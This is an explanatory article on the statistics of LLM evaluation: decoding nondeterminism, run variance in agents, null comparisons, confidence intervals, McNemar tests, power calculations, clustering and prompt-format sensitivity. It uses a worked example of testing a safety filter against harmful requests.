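Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, the same prompt then always produces the same answer, so some researchers use this setting to avoid repeated runs.

In practice the answers still vary, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) explains why. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so one user's result depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change is enough to alter which one the model picks,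 and the rest of the answer follows from that token.

To demonstrate this, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company replaced the server's calculation routines with ones that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate test workload.

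In newer measurements, the type of chip mattered even more. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small open models with greedy decoding on three types of Nvidia chip. Depending on the model and test, 31 to 100 percent of problems (median about 85 percent) produced different text on at least two of the chips. On a single type of chip, changing how the server grouped requests altered up to 25 percent of the outputs. New calculation routines eliminated the differences between chips in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

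Runs that produce different text often get the same score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation was 9 percentage points on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition, but only 1 point on the 500 problems of MATH500. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation. Developers can make this kind of change if they run their own models, but usually not if they rent one. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers' interfaces either don't let users control the random seed or don't keep outputs the same when the infrastructure changes.

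Even perfectly repeatable answers would leave noise in the results. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. Greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into certain success and every chance below it into certain failure. This removes the prediction noise of 1/6 but raises the data noise from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. Wang's measurements on the coding test CRUXEval fit this account. Total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but data noise was the larger part at 0.2 and prediction noise was the larger part at 0.8.

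Greedy decoding can also change the average score. If the chances in Miller's example run from one third to 1, greedy decoding raises the average from 67 to 75 percent. In practice, the change can be larger and in the opposite direction. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the DeepSWE-preview agent solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4 percent at zero. A Devstral-2 agent scored about the same at both of its settings.

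Greedy decoding can hide rare failures in a safety test. A model with a 10 percent chance of answering each of 200 harmful requests at its normal temperature would give about 20 unsafe answers per run, but might give none at temperature zero. A company should therefore test its pipeline at the temperature its product uses, and repeat the runs to reduce noise.

### Small differences grow in agents

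An agent works through a task in many steps, each depending on the ones before it. Bjarnason and colleagues studied how this affects scores by testing three models, each with two agent programs and two temperature settings, in 60,000 task attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs was still 1.0 to 1.8 points.

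Two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first 1 percent of their text. In one case at temperature zero, a model had to change how the web framework Django handles pages of results. Two attempts began with the same 93 tokens, and then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first attempt searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

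*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) found that this variation can hide differences between whole systems. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the researchers scored each result by AUC, the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen late flight as riskier than a randomly chosen on-time one. They tested six pairings of an agent program with a 2026 model, running each pairing 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. The researchers estimate that reliable comparisons would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing.

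That study used a single task, and scores averaged over many tasks are more stable. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale for five runs of a coding benchmark, even though 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time. Scores on a single task can vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

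### Six ablations with a true effect of zero

*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of how run-to-run variation can look like a component's effect. The pipeline suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. A search step that uses no language model makes a shortlist of candidate diseases, and the open model Gemma 4 26B then plays four roles. The Diagnostician reorders the shortlist. The Verifier confirms, flags or refutes the top candidate, the Interrogator proposes a follow-up test, and the Narrator writes a summary. The main score is the share of patients whose correct disease ends up ranked first.

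Only the Diagnostician can affect this score, because the other three agents start work after it has fixed the order. Chen nevertheless removed each of them in turn and reran the pipeline on 624 patients, most of whom had metabolic diseases, with shortlists of 10 and 30 candidates. Each rerun called the Diagnostician again at a temperature of 0.3. The full pipeline had scored 36.4 percent with the shorter list and 43.6 percent with the longer one. The removals changed these scores by the following amounts, in percentage points:

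| Agent removed | Shortlist of 10 | Shortlist of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | −1.28 (p = 0.36) | −1.76 (p = 0.19) |
| Narrator | +2.40 (p = 0.063) | +0.80 (p = 0.58) |
| Interrogator | +0.80 (p = 0.52) | +0.16 (p = 1.00) |

The true effect is zero in all six cases, but a developer who looked only at the scores might conclude that the Verifier improves diagnosis by more than a point and that the Narrator harms it. The first conclusion would be especially tempting because both shortlists seem to support it and developers who add a reviewing step expect it to help.

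More outcomes changed than the net differences show. With the longer shortlist, removing the Verifier changed the outcome for 57 patients, and the net fall of 1.76 points implies 34 losses and 23 gains. The Diagnostician had given different scores in all 57 cases. If chance alone decides the direction of each change, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{57}/624$, or 1.2 points. About 95 percent of such comparisons would then fall within 2.4 points of zero, as all six of Chen's differences do.

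Chen is too pessimistic in warning that the paper's confidence intervals, which come from resampling patients, leave out variation between runs. Each patient's result already contains its own random draw, so a comparison across patients includes prediction noise as well as data noise. The table supports this, since the paired tests found no significant effect in any of the six cases. The intervals would miss only something that shifts a whole run at once. The more serious risk is interpreting a difference between two runs without any test, which Chen says papers on multi-agent systems routinely do.

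Chen recommends reporting any ablation alongside how much the unchanged pipeline varies between reruns, and checking whether the removed component can affect the score at all. The second check requires no extra resources. If Chen had reused the Diagnostician's stored output, all six differences would have been exactly zero.

### Running a null comparison before an ablation

Chen's reruns amount to a null comparison, which any developer can run deliberately. Before removing the filter, the company runs its full pipeline twice on the same requests and treats the second run as the ablated arm. The second run has to repeat every step that the ablation will repeat, including the critic and the grader. This adds little extra work because both runs can also count towards the ablation's repeated runs of the full pipeline.

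The most useful result is the number of requests whose outcome changed, $c$. The net difference between the two runs can be close to zero by luck, as it was when Chen removed the Interrogator. For scores of 0 or 1, the standard error of a difference due only to chance is approximately

$$SE_{\text{null}} = \frac{\sqrt{c}}{n}$$

If 4 of the company's 200 harmful requests changed outcome between two runs, the standard error of the difference would be 1 percentage point, and differences of up to about 2 points between single runs would be unremarkable. Averaging four runs per arm would halve that range. Since four changes are too few for a precise estimate, the company should repeat the null comparison several times. If the range is still wider than the effect it wants to detect, it needs more runs or more requests before starting the ablation.

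A null comparison can also reveal faults in the experiment. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for one of their models inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight used different prompts. The outputs differed on up to 37.6 percent of problems that would otherwise have matched, which looked like an effect of the hardware. To catch such faults, the two null runs should be as far apart in time as the arms of the ablation will be, and should use the same mix of machines. In the ablation itself, the company can alternate requests between the arms so that any change in the model or server affects both.

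Developers can test a grader in the same way. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) proposes giving a judge two identical answers and counting how often it prefers one of them.

Both arms of a null comparison run the same pipeline, so the data noise cancels and only prediction noise remains. An ablation result well outside the null range is therefore good evidence that the arms differ on these 200 requests. But the filter may help with some kinds of request and not others, so its average effect would change with a different set of requests. To make a claim about requests outside the test, the company still needs the paired standard error, calculated from the differences on each request.

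## Small test sets and statistical power

All the intervals so far, including the paired one, assume that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem guarantees this for large samples, but the sample size needed depends on the rates. The approximation is poor for counts as small as the company's 6 unsafe answers and 12 changed requests.

### Intervals for rates near zero

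The width of the usual interval depends on the observed rate, so a test that happens to find few failures also looks very precise. The interval has zero width when there are no failures, and it extends below zero when there are one to three failures in 200.

In a safety test, these errors tend to make the pipeline look too safe. Suppose the true unsafe-answer rate is 3 percent and the company repeats its test many times, with 200 new requests each time. The usual 95 percent interval contains the true rate in only about 93 of 100 repetitions. It lies entirely below the true rate in about 6 of the others and entirely above it in fewer than 1.

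Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to measure how often confidence intervals from small tests contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracy values evenly between 0 and 1. For each value, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). The usual 95 percent intervals contained the true value 92.5 percent of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95 percent. On a real 20-question test of tool use, the usual intervals extended beyond the possible range for some models and had zero width for others.

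Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at that true rate instead of at the observed one. Solving for the limits gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

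where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $z$ is 1.96. For 6 unsafe answers in 200, the centre is 3.9 percent, which gives the interval of 1.4 to 6.4 percent mentioned earlier. The usual interval, 0.6 to 5.4 percent, is too optimistic at both ends.

The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $s$ unsafe answers in $n$ requests, the probabilities of the possible rates follow a Beta distribution:

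$$\theta \mid s, n \;\sim\; \mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+n-s)$$

For the company this is Beta(7, 195), and its middle 95 percent also runs from 1.4 to 6.4 percent. Unlike a confidence interval, this range can be read the way most readers want, as having a 95 percent probability of containing the true rate. That reading depends on the starting assumption, which is unrealistic for a model that refuses most harmful requests. The assumption hardly matters with 200 requests, but with 20 it would pull the estimate noticeably towards one half.

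Miller recommends the usual interval, which does not conflict with the advice of Bowyer and colleagues for tests with thousands of items. They deliberately give no minimum size at which the usual interval becomes safe, because that depends on the rate and on how the items relate to each other. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and performs no worse on large tests, so there is little reason to use anything else for a single rate.

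### McNemar's test on the twelve changed requests

For the difference between the arms, the standard method is McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose outcome changed. If the filter had no effect, each changed request would be equally likely to go from unsafe to safe or from safe to unsafe, like a coin toss. The company saw 10 changes in one direction and 2 in the other. The chance of a split at least that uneven in 12 tosses is

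$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 12 + 66}{2^{12}} = 0.039$$

The three numbers in the numerator count the ways to get zero, one or two changes in the less common direction, and the factor of 2 accounts for an equally extreme result in the other direction. The same data gave a p-value of about 0.07 when the company treated the arms as separate samples, so pairing alone brings the result below the conventional 0.05 threshold.

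That is a modest gain in evidence, and the p-value depends on the version of the test. The large-sample version divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum (64/12, or 5.3), which gives a p-value of 0.02. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five versions in simulations with 500 items. All kept false positives within about one percentage point of the intended 5 percent, but the exact version had about 3 points less power. The versions can also disagree about significance. For one pair of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala got a p-value of 0.049 from the large-sample version and 0.054 from the exact one. A company should choose its version before it sees the data, and the exact one is safer with only 12 changes.

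The exact test also requires at least six changed items for a significant result, because five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03. On a test of 40 harmful requests, a pipeline that fails 7 percent of the time would give about three unsafe answers, so even a perfect filter could not produce a significant result.

### How many requests a test needs

The company can work out in advance how many requests it needs. Let $b$ be the true share of requests that change from unsafe to safe when it adds the filter, and $c$ the share that change the other way. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80 percent power, the number of requests is approximately

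$$n = \frac{7.85\,\bigl[\,b + c - (b-c)^2\,\bigr]}{(b-c)^2}$$

The bracket is the variance of the difference on one request, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 0.84 is the value for 80 percent power. If the true shares are the 5 percent and 1 percent the company observed, it needs about 290 harmful requests, or a little over 300 for the exact test. If each arm had its own set of requests, each set would need about 460. With the company's 200 requests, the test had only 55 to 65 percent power, depending on the version used.

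The null comparison gives a first estimate of $c$. If 4 of 200 requests change outcome between two identical runs, about 1 percent turn unsafe by chance, and about the same share turn safe. The formula then gives these numbers of requests:

| Net fall in the unsafe-answer rate | No requests turn unsafe by chance | 1 percent do | 3 percent do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 190 | 290 | 480 |
| 2 points | 380 | 780 | 1,560 |
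| 1 point | 780 | 2,350 | 5,490 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly twice as many test requests when no requests turn unsafe by chance, and more than three times as many when 3 percent do. Averaging over repeated runs removes some of the chance changes, so the company can use a column further to the left in the table.

The formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference a test of fixed size would detect with 80 percent power. For 200 requests of which 6 percent change, it is 4.8 points. Miller gives a general version for repeated runs, with two worked examples that both use the incorrect variance noted in the discussion of pairing. With the correct variance, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 730 questions instead of Miller's 969, and answering each of 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the minimum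 detectable effect from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

Many sample-size calculators assume separate samples and return the number of items per arm. A user might then multiply that number by one minus the correlation between the arms to allow for pairing, but Kotawala shows that this gives about half the correct number with three common calculators or formulas. For accuracies of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

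*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulation for designs that no formula covers. The researcher assumes an effect, generates thousands of artificial data sets of the planned size, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the test detects the effect. Realistic assumptions are hard to choose, so the paper advises trying a range. It also warns against the common habit of calculating power afterwards from the observed effect, which only restates the p-value.

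Comparisons by a model judge need extra items, because some verdicts are unusable. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) has a judge compare each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and drops ties and pairs on which the two verdicts differ. The dropped pairs made up 15 to 23 percent of the total when the two models were close in quality. Showing that a judge prefers one arm's answers 55 percent of the time takes about 780 usable comparisons, or about 980 prompts if a fifth are unusable.

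*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a limit on what adding items can achieve when a model does the grading. If the judge favours one arm, that error is the same with 200 requests as with 20,000.

### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

Low power hides useful components and exaggerates the effects of those that reach significance. With 200 requests, the smallest significant difference is 3 percentage points, which occurs when six outcomes change in one direction and none in the other. A filter whose true effect is 2 points can therefore reach significance only in a run that overstates its effect.

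Suppose 3 percent of requests turn safe, because of the filter or by chance, and 1 percent turn unsafe, for a true effect of 2 points. The exact test on 200 requests would show a significant difference about one time in six, and in those cases the observed difference would average about 4 points, twice the true effect. The company observed an effect of this size, so a filter half as good could have produced its result by chance.

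Statisticians call this exaggeration a Type M error (M for magnitude), and they call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S error (S for sign). Card and colleagues calculate a similar case in which two models agree on 90 percent of 500 test items and one is truly 2 points better. The test has about 25 percent power, and significant results overstate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80 percent and the factor falls to 1.1.

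Exaggerated effect estimates matter most when researchers publish or ship only significant results. A company that tests twenty small improvements on 200 requests and keeps the significant ones will find that the gains shrink when it measures the combined system. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the chosen components again on new requests and reporting the second estimate.

A small test that finds no effect is equally easy to misread. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much model judges' verdicts change when their instructions are reworded. An early version with three judges reported no meaningful effect on a factuality task. In a later version with 24 judges, the effect was small enough to ignore for only 4 of them. On two of the other tasks, more than half the individual results came from tests too small to detect an effect of the size they reported.

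### Variants of the same request

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. Items in test sets often aren't, because varying an existing request takes less work than writing a new one. A developer may paraphrase one harmful request five ways, translate it into ten languages or change only the name of the substance. Items that share an origin form a cluster, and the pipeline tends to succeed or fail on the whole cluster.

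In the extreme case, the pipeline treats all wordings of a request alike, and the variants add no information. If the company's 200 requests were 50 originals with four wordings each, the company would then have only 50 independent results. The ten requests that became safe might come from only three originals. Even if no originals changed in the other direction, three changes would give a p-value of 0.25 instead of 0.04.

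Usually the variants agree partly, and clustered standard errors measure how much. For a paired comparison, let $d_i$ be the difference between the arms on item $i$ and $\bar d$ the average difference. The clustered standard error is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Bigr)^2}$$

The analyst adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If the deviations in a cluster all go in the same direction, the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

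Researchers cannot tell from a test's design alone how large the correction for clustering will be. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage.

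Clustered standard errors also need enough clusters to be accurate. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they still gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters was accurate at every test size. A simple alternative for a company with 50 originals is to average the scores across the wordings of each original and treat the 50 averages as the data.

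*PACE* (2026), which tests a safety component that restricts what an agent may do with its tools, is a good example of cautious reporting. Its main tables give only point estimates, but it adds a Wilson interval for its result on adaptive attacks and resamples whole tasks when several attacks share a task. Its ablation is a single run with a single seed, so the paper only describes the differences in that run and does not claim that any component has a significant effect.

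### Which gaps existing tests can detect

Card and colleagues raised the alarm about power in language research in 2020, when the tests in question were collections such as GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. For each task they estimated the smallest improvement over the best model that the test could reliably detect, and compared it with the average improvement that papers claimed:

| Task | Test items | Minimum detectable improvement (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
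|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

They estimated that only 46 percent of the published comparisons had adequate power. Human evaluations were even weaker, and 69 percent of those they surveyed from a 2019 conference used 100 items or fewer.

These tasks have long been too easy for new models, but Kotawala found the same problem on newer leaderboards. Kotawala defines a resolution ratio as the number of items in a test divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 percent power. A gap is unresolved if its ratio is below 1. Of 40 comparisons of small open models, 11 were unresolved, including all 7 with a gap of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top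 ten were unresolved.

The company's ratio is 200/287, or 0.7, and its exact p-value is below 0.05. These results are consistent because significance requires a difference of about 2 standard errors, while a ratio of 1 requires 2.8. As Kotawala acknowledges, the ratio contains the same information as the p-value for a single comparison, but a developer can read directly from the ratio how much larger the test should have been.

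When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as clusters, the number of unresolved gaps rose from 4 to 6. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a gap that would take 432 questions to detect without clustering. But the gap came mainly from a few subjects, and with clustering it would take 13,621 questions to detect. Clustering by subject is right for a claim about subjects in general but too strict for a claim about these 14. Other ways of grouping the questions gave between 5 and 9 unresolved gaps, so papers should explain their choice of clusters as fully as their results.

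Some developers now publish the minimum detectable effect with their tests. *Music I Care About* (2026), a benchmark of how well models perceive music, lists it for each test size, and 300 questions are enough to detect a 6-point gap.

### Safety tests

Differences between models are harder to detect in safety tests than on leaderboards, because harm rates are low and the test sets are small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight public test sets to detect that one model has half the harm rate of another. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, power ranges from 15 percent for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59 percent for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). AdvBench and HarmBench, the two most widely cited sets of harmful prompts, have 23 and 19 percent power. An ordinary two-sided test would need 4,670 prompts per model for 80 percent power. At a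 harm rate of 8 percent, four of the eight sets are large enough.

These figures assume separate samples, but an ablation can test both versions on the same prompts and so need fewer of them. If a filter halved the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent and no request turned unsafe by chance, a paired test would need about 1,560 prompts, which is still three times the size of AdvBench. The same work notes that a set too small to compare two models may still be large enough to show that one model's harm rate is below some limit, which is easier.

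*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used test sets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that many studies run only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, often without explaining how they chose them. With 75 failures on 150 prompts, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from 42 to 58 percent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same range of set sizes as typical. Its own tests of 50 prompts can detect only differences of at least about 28 percentage points, and pooling four tasks lowers this minimum to about 14.

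Beyer and colleagues re-examined a paper's claim that OpenAI's o1 resisted more harmful prompts than its competitors and refused fewer harmless ones. They read the scores off a chart and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 313 harmful prompts, o1 responded safely to about 274 and Claude to 247 (p = 0.004). On 250 harmless prompts, o1 answered about 232 and Claude 222 (p = 0.12). The public data therefore do not establish the second improvement. Beyer and colleagues add that the paper's conclusion stands, because the paper also used larger internal test sets.

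Their test treats the two models as separate samples because the chart gives only totals. Item-level results could settle whether the two models' refusal rates differ significantly. Claude wrongly refused about 28 of the harmless prompts, and o1 about 18. If Claude also refused at least 13 of the 18 prompts that o1 refused, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.04 or less. Publishing one line per prompt would take very little effort and let any reader check this.

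The evidence for the first improvement also depends on whether humans or an automated grader rate the answers. Human reviewers rated 92 percent of o1's responses to the harmful prompts as safe and 90 percent of Claude's, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.38). The automated grader had underrated the safety of both models' responses, Claude's more than o1's.

Implementation details also affected the results. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts, using five reasonable setups that differed in the conversation template, the filtering of unusual characters and the model's numerical precision. The measured success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent. Each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so some of the spread may be chance, but chance cannot explain the 47 percent measured in another setup that left out the system prompt. A larger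 test set would make each measurement more precise but would not correct for a wrong setup.

### When a small set is the better choice

There is a good argument for small test sets, because large public ones often contain simple, repetitive items that no longer challenge current models, and experts can write realistic items only slowly. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label, and FrontierMath, for which more than 60 mathematicians wrote around 300 problems. Choosing the right questions matters more than getting a precise score. Kotawala also treats precision and relevance as separate issues, since a test can detect a difference in scores and still fail to measure what its designers intended.

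Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Some safety tests need hundreds of thousands of model calls per prompt, so requiring large test sets would exclude researchers with small budgets. Fifty prompts are enough to detect a large effect. They also cite work in which 100 well-chosen questions closely predicted a model's score on a test with more than 15,000 questions. That result is less useful for ablations, because predicting a model's overall score to within a few points is much easier than detecting a 2-point difference between two versions of one pipeline.

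The argument is right about which items to use, but it does not make the intervals narrower. Choosing items on which the component can affect the outcome does help. Most of the company's 200 requests provided no information about the filter, because the model refused them with or without it. Suppose experts wrote requests that the unprotected pipeline answers unsafely 50 percent of the time instead of 7 percent, and the shares of requests whose outcomes the filter changes in each direction grew in proportion. About 35 such requests would give the same power as the original 290.

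The company would have to select these requests carefully. If it kept the ones that failed in a first run and reused that run as the arm without the filter, regression to the mean would make any filter look effective, because some of the failures were bad luck. It should do new runs of both arms on the chosen requests. The resulting rates would also not measure how often users get unsafe answers, since real users send few requests this difficult.

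## Prompt wording, answer format and grading

The company's result depends on which requests it selects and also on choices it makes once for all of them, such as the wording of the model's instructions, the answer format and the grader.

### How much wording changes a score

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared ten random prompt formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The formats differed only in punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering style. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Format also affected comparisons between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. When one model beat the other by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14 percent chance that another format would reverse the result by at least 2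 points. In 76 percent of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significance test run on one format accounts for random variation in the test items but not for the choice of format.

Part of the problem was the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the other options, without having the model write an answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this scoring with having a model grade written answers, using 12 paraphrased templates on each of six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25 and 90 percent under probability scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model graded written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

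Rankings also became more stable. The rank correlation between two templates is 1 if both put the models in the same order. For the four open models that Hua and colleagues scored both ways, the average correlation on ARC-Challenge rose from about 0.3 to 0.92. It rose less on two other multiple-choice sets, to 0.74 and 0.50. Rule-based grading can also produce stable rankings. On the mathematics test MATH, where the rules recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 without a model grader.

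Average scores can stay stable across templates even when the grades on many individual questions change. Human graders judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and the verdict was the same for every template on only 73 percent of questions. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the average. They are less likely to cancel out in an ablation whose result depends on a dozen changed requests.

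Some formatting choices change scores much more than paraphrasing does. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 separators, the scores of three small open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, varied by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o's score ranged from 33 percent with "?" to 79 percent with "@". Su and colleagues could put any of the open models they compared in first place by choosing the separator.

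However, the range exaggerates the typical effect. GPT-4o averaged 69 percent with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark accounts for more than half of that variance. Few developers would separate examples with a question mark, and a model might treat it as part of the text. Naming the separator in the instructions raised one model's score by 14 points, which suggests that some of the loss came from misidentifying where the examples ended.

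Results from 2026 are mixed. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that frontier models are sensitive to prompts in much the same way as smaller open ones. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2 percent, and the variation was large enough to reorder leaderboards. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), by contrast, compared no instructions, an expert persona and a restricted answer format on 1,037 law school admission questions and found no significant effect. GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores each changed by at most 2 points in every comparison. But the frontier models scored 97 to 99 percent, which left little room for any prompt to help. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive, and that adding one worked example to the prompt substantially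 reduces sensitivity.

A careful paraphrase will therefore probably move a current model's average score by a few points at most. That is small for a leaderboard but about the size of the effect the company hopes to measure. This evidence also comes only from capability tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats format sensitivity in safety tests as a concern still to be tested, not an established effect. It recommends that studies publish at least the exact template, the decoding settings, the order of items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores.

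Both arms of an ablation can use the same wording, which cancels out the wording's general effect on the model's safety. The component's effect can still vary between wordings. If the filter's effect varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, a test with a single wording would have 2 points of uncertainty that more requests or runs could not reduce. Using four wordings in both arms would halve that uncertainty.

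### When removing a component changes the question

Ablation studies often cannot keep the text the same in both arms. Removing a component can take away instructions that other steps depend on, as it did with Liu's tool-use text, and can change the format of the final answer.

Omitting one line from a prompt can have a large effect on measured accuracy. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested five wordings of the instructions for MMLU. Accuracy with four of them ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off at the output limit. Without the fifth version, prompt wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the average score. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised that share to 70 percent.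 If a component's prompt contained the only instruction about answer format, an ablation would make the component look essential even if its actual function did nothing.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) investigated this problem on a much larger scale, in a preregistered study with 60,112 scored answers. Gringras compared calling six models directly with running them in three scaffolds. A scaffold is the code that arranges model calls into a pipeline. In the ReAct scaffold, the model could reason and use simple tools over several steps. In the critic scaffold, the model drafted an answer, a second call to the same model reviewed it, and the model could then revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split each question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls and combined the results.

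Of the four tests, BBQ looks for social stereotypes, TruthfulQA looks for common misconceptions, and a sycophancy test checks whether the model agrees with an opinion the user has expressed. The fourth, made from XSTest and OR-Bench, checks that a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Averaged over all four, 75.9 percent of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1 percent with ReAct, 75.0 percent with the critic and 68.6 percent with map-reduce. The fall for map-reduce was 7.3 points (95 percent interval 6.4 to 8.1). The two smaller falls were statistically significant but within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance.

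Splitting up a task lowered scores most on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA (19.3 points) and BBQ (about 8), while the score on the refusal test rose by 8.4. When Gringras recorded the text of each call, 75 of 150 original questions contained answer options or similar markers, compared with only 8 of 423 sub-questions. The models had answered open questions, and the final call, which did see the options, had to turn their answers into a choice. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that splitting up a task weakens a model's safety training.

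Gringras then added the options to every sub-question, with a note to take them into account, and ran five of the models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. The table gives the number of answers scored as safe:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
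| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60 percent. The share was 91 percent for Opus, 40 percent for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. Lost options are therefore the main explanation for the fall on these two tests, though not for every model. The note also changed the instructions, so it is not certain that the options themselves helped.

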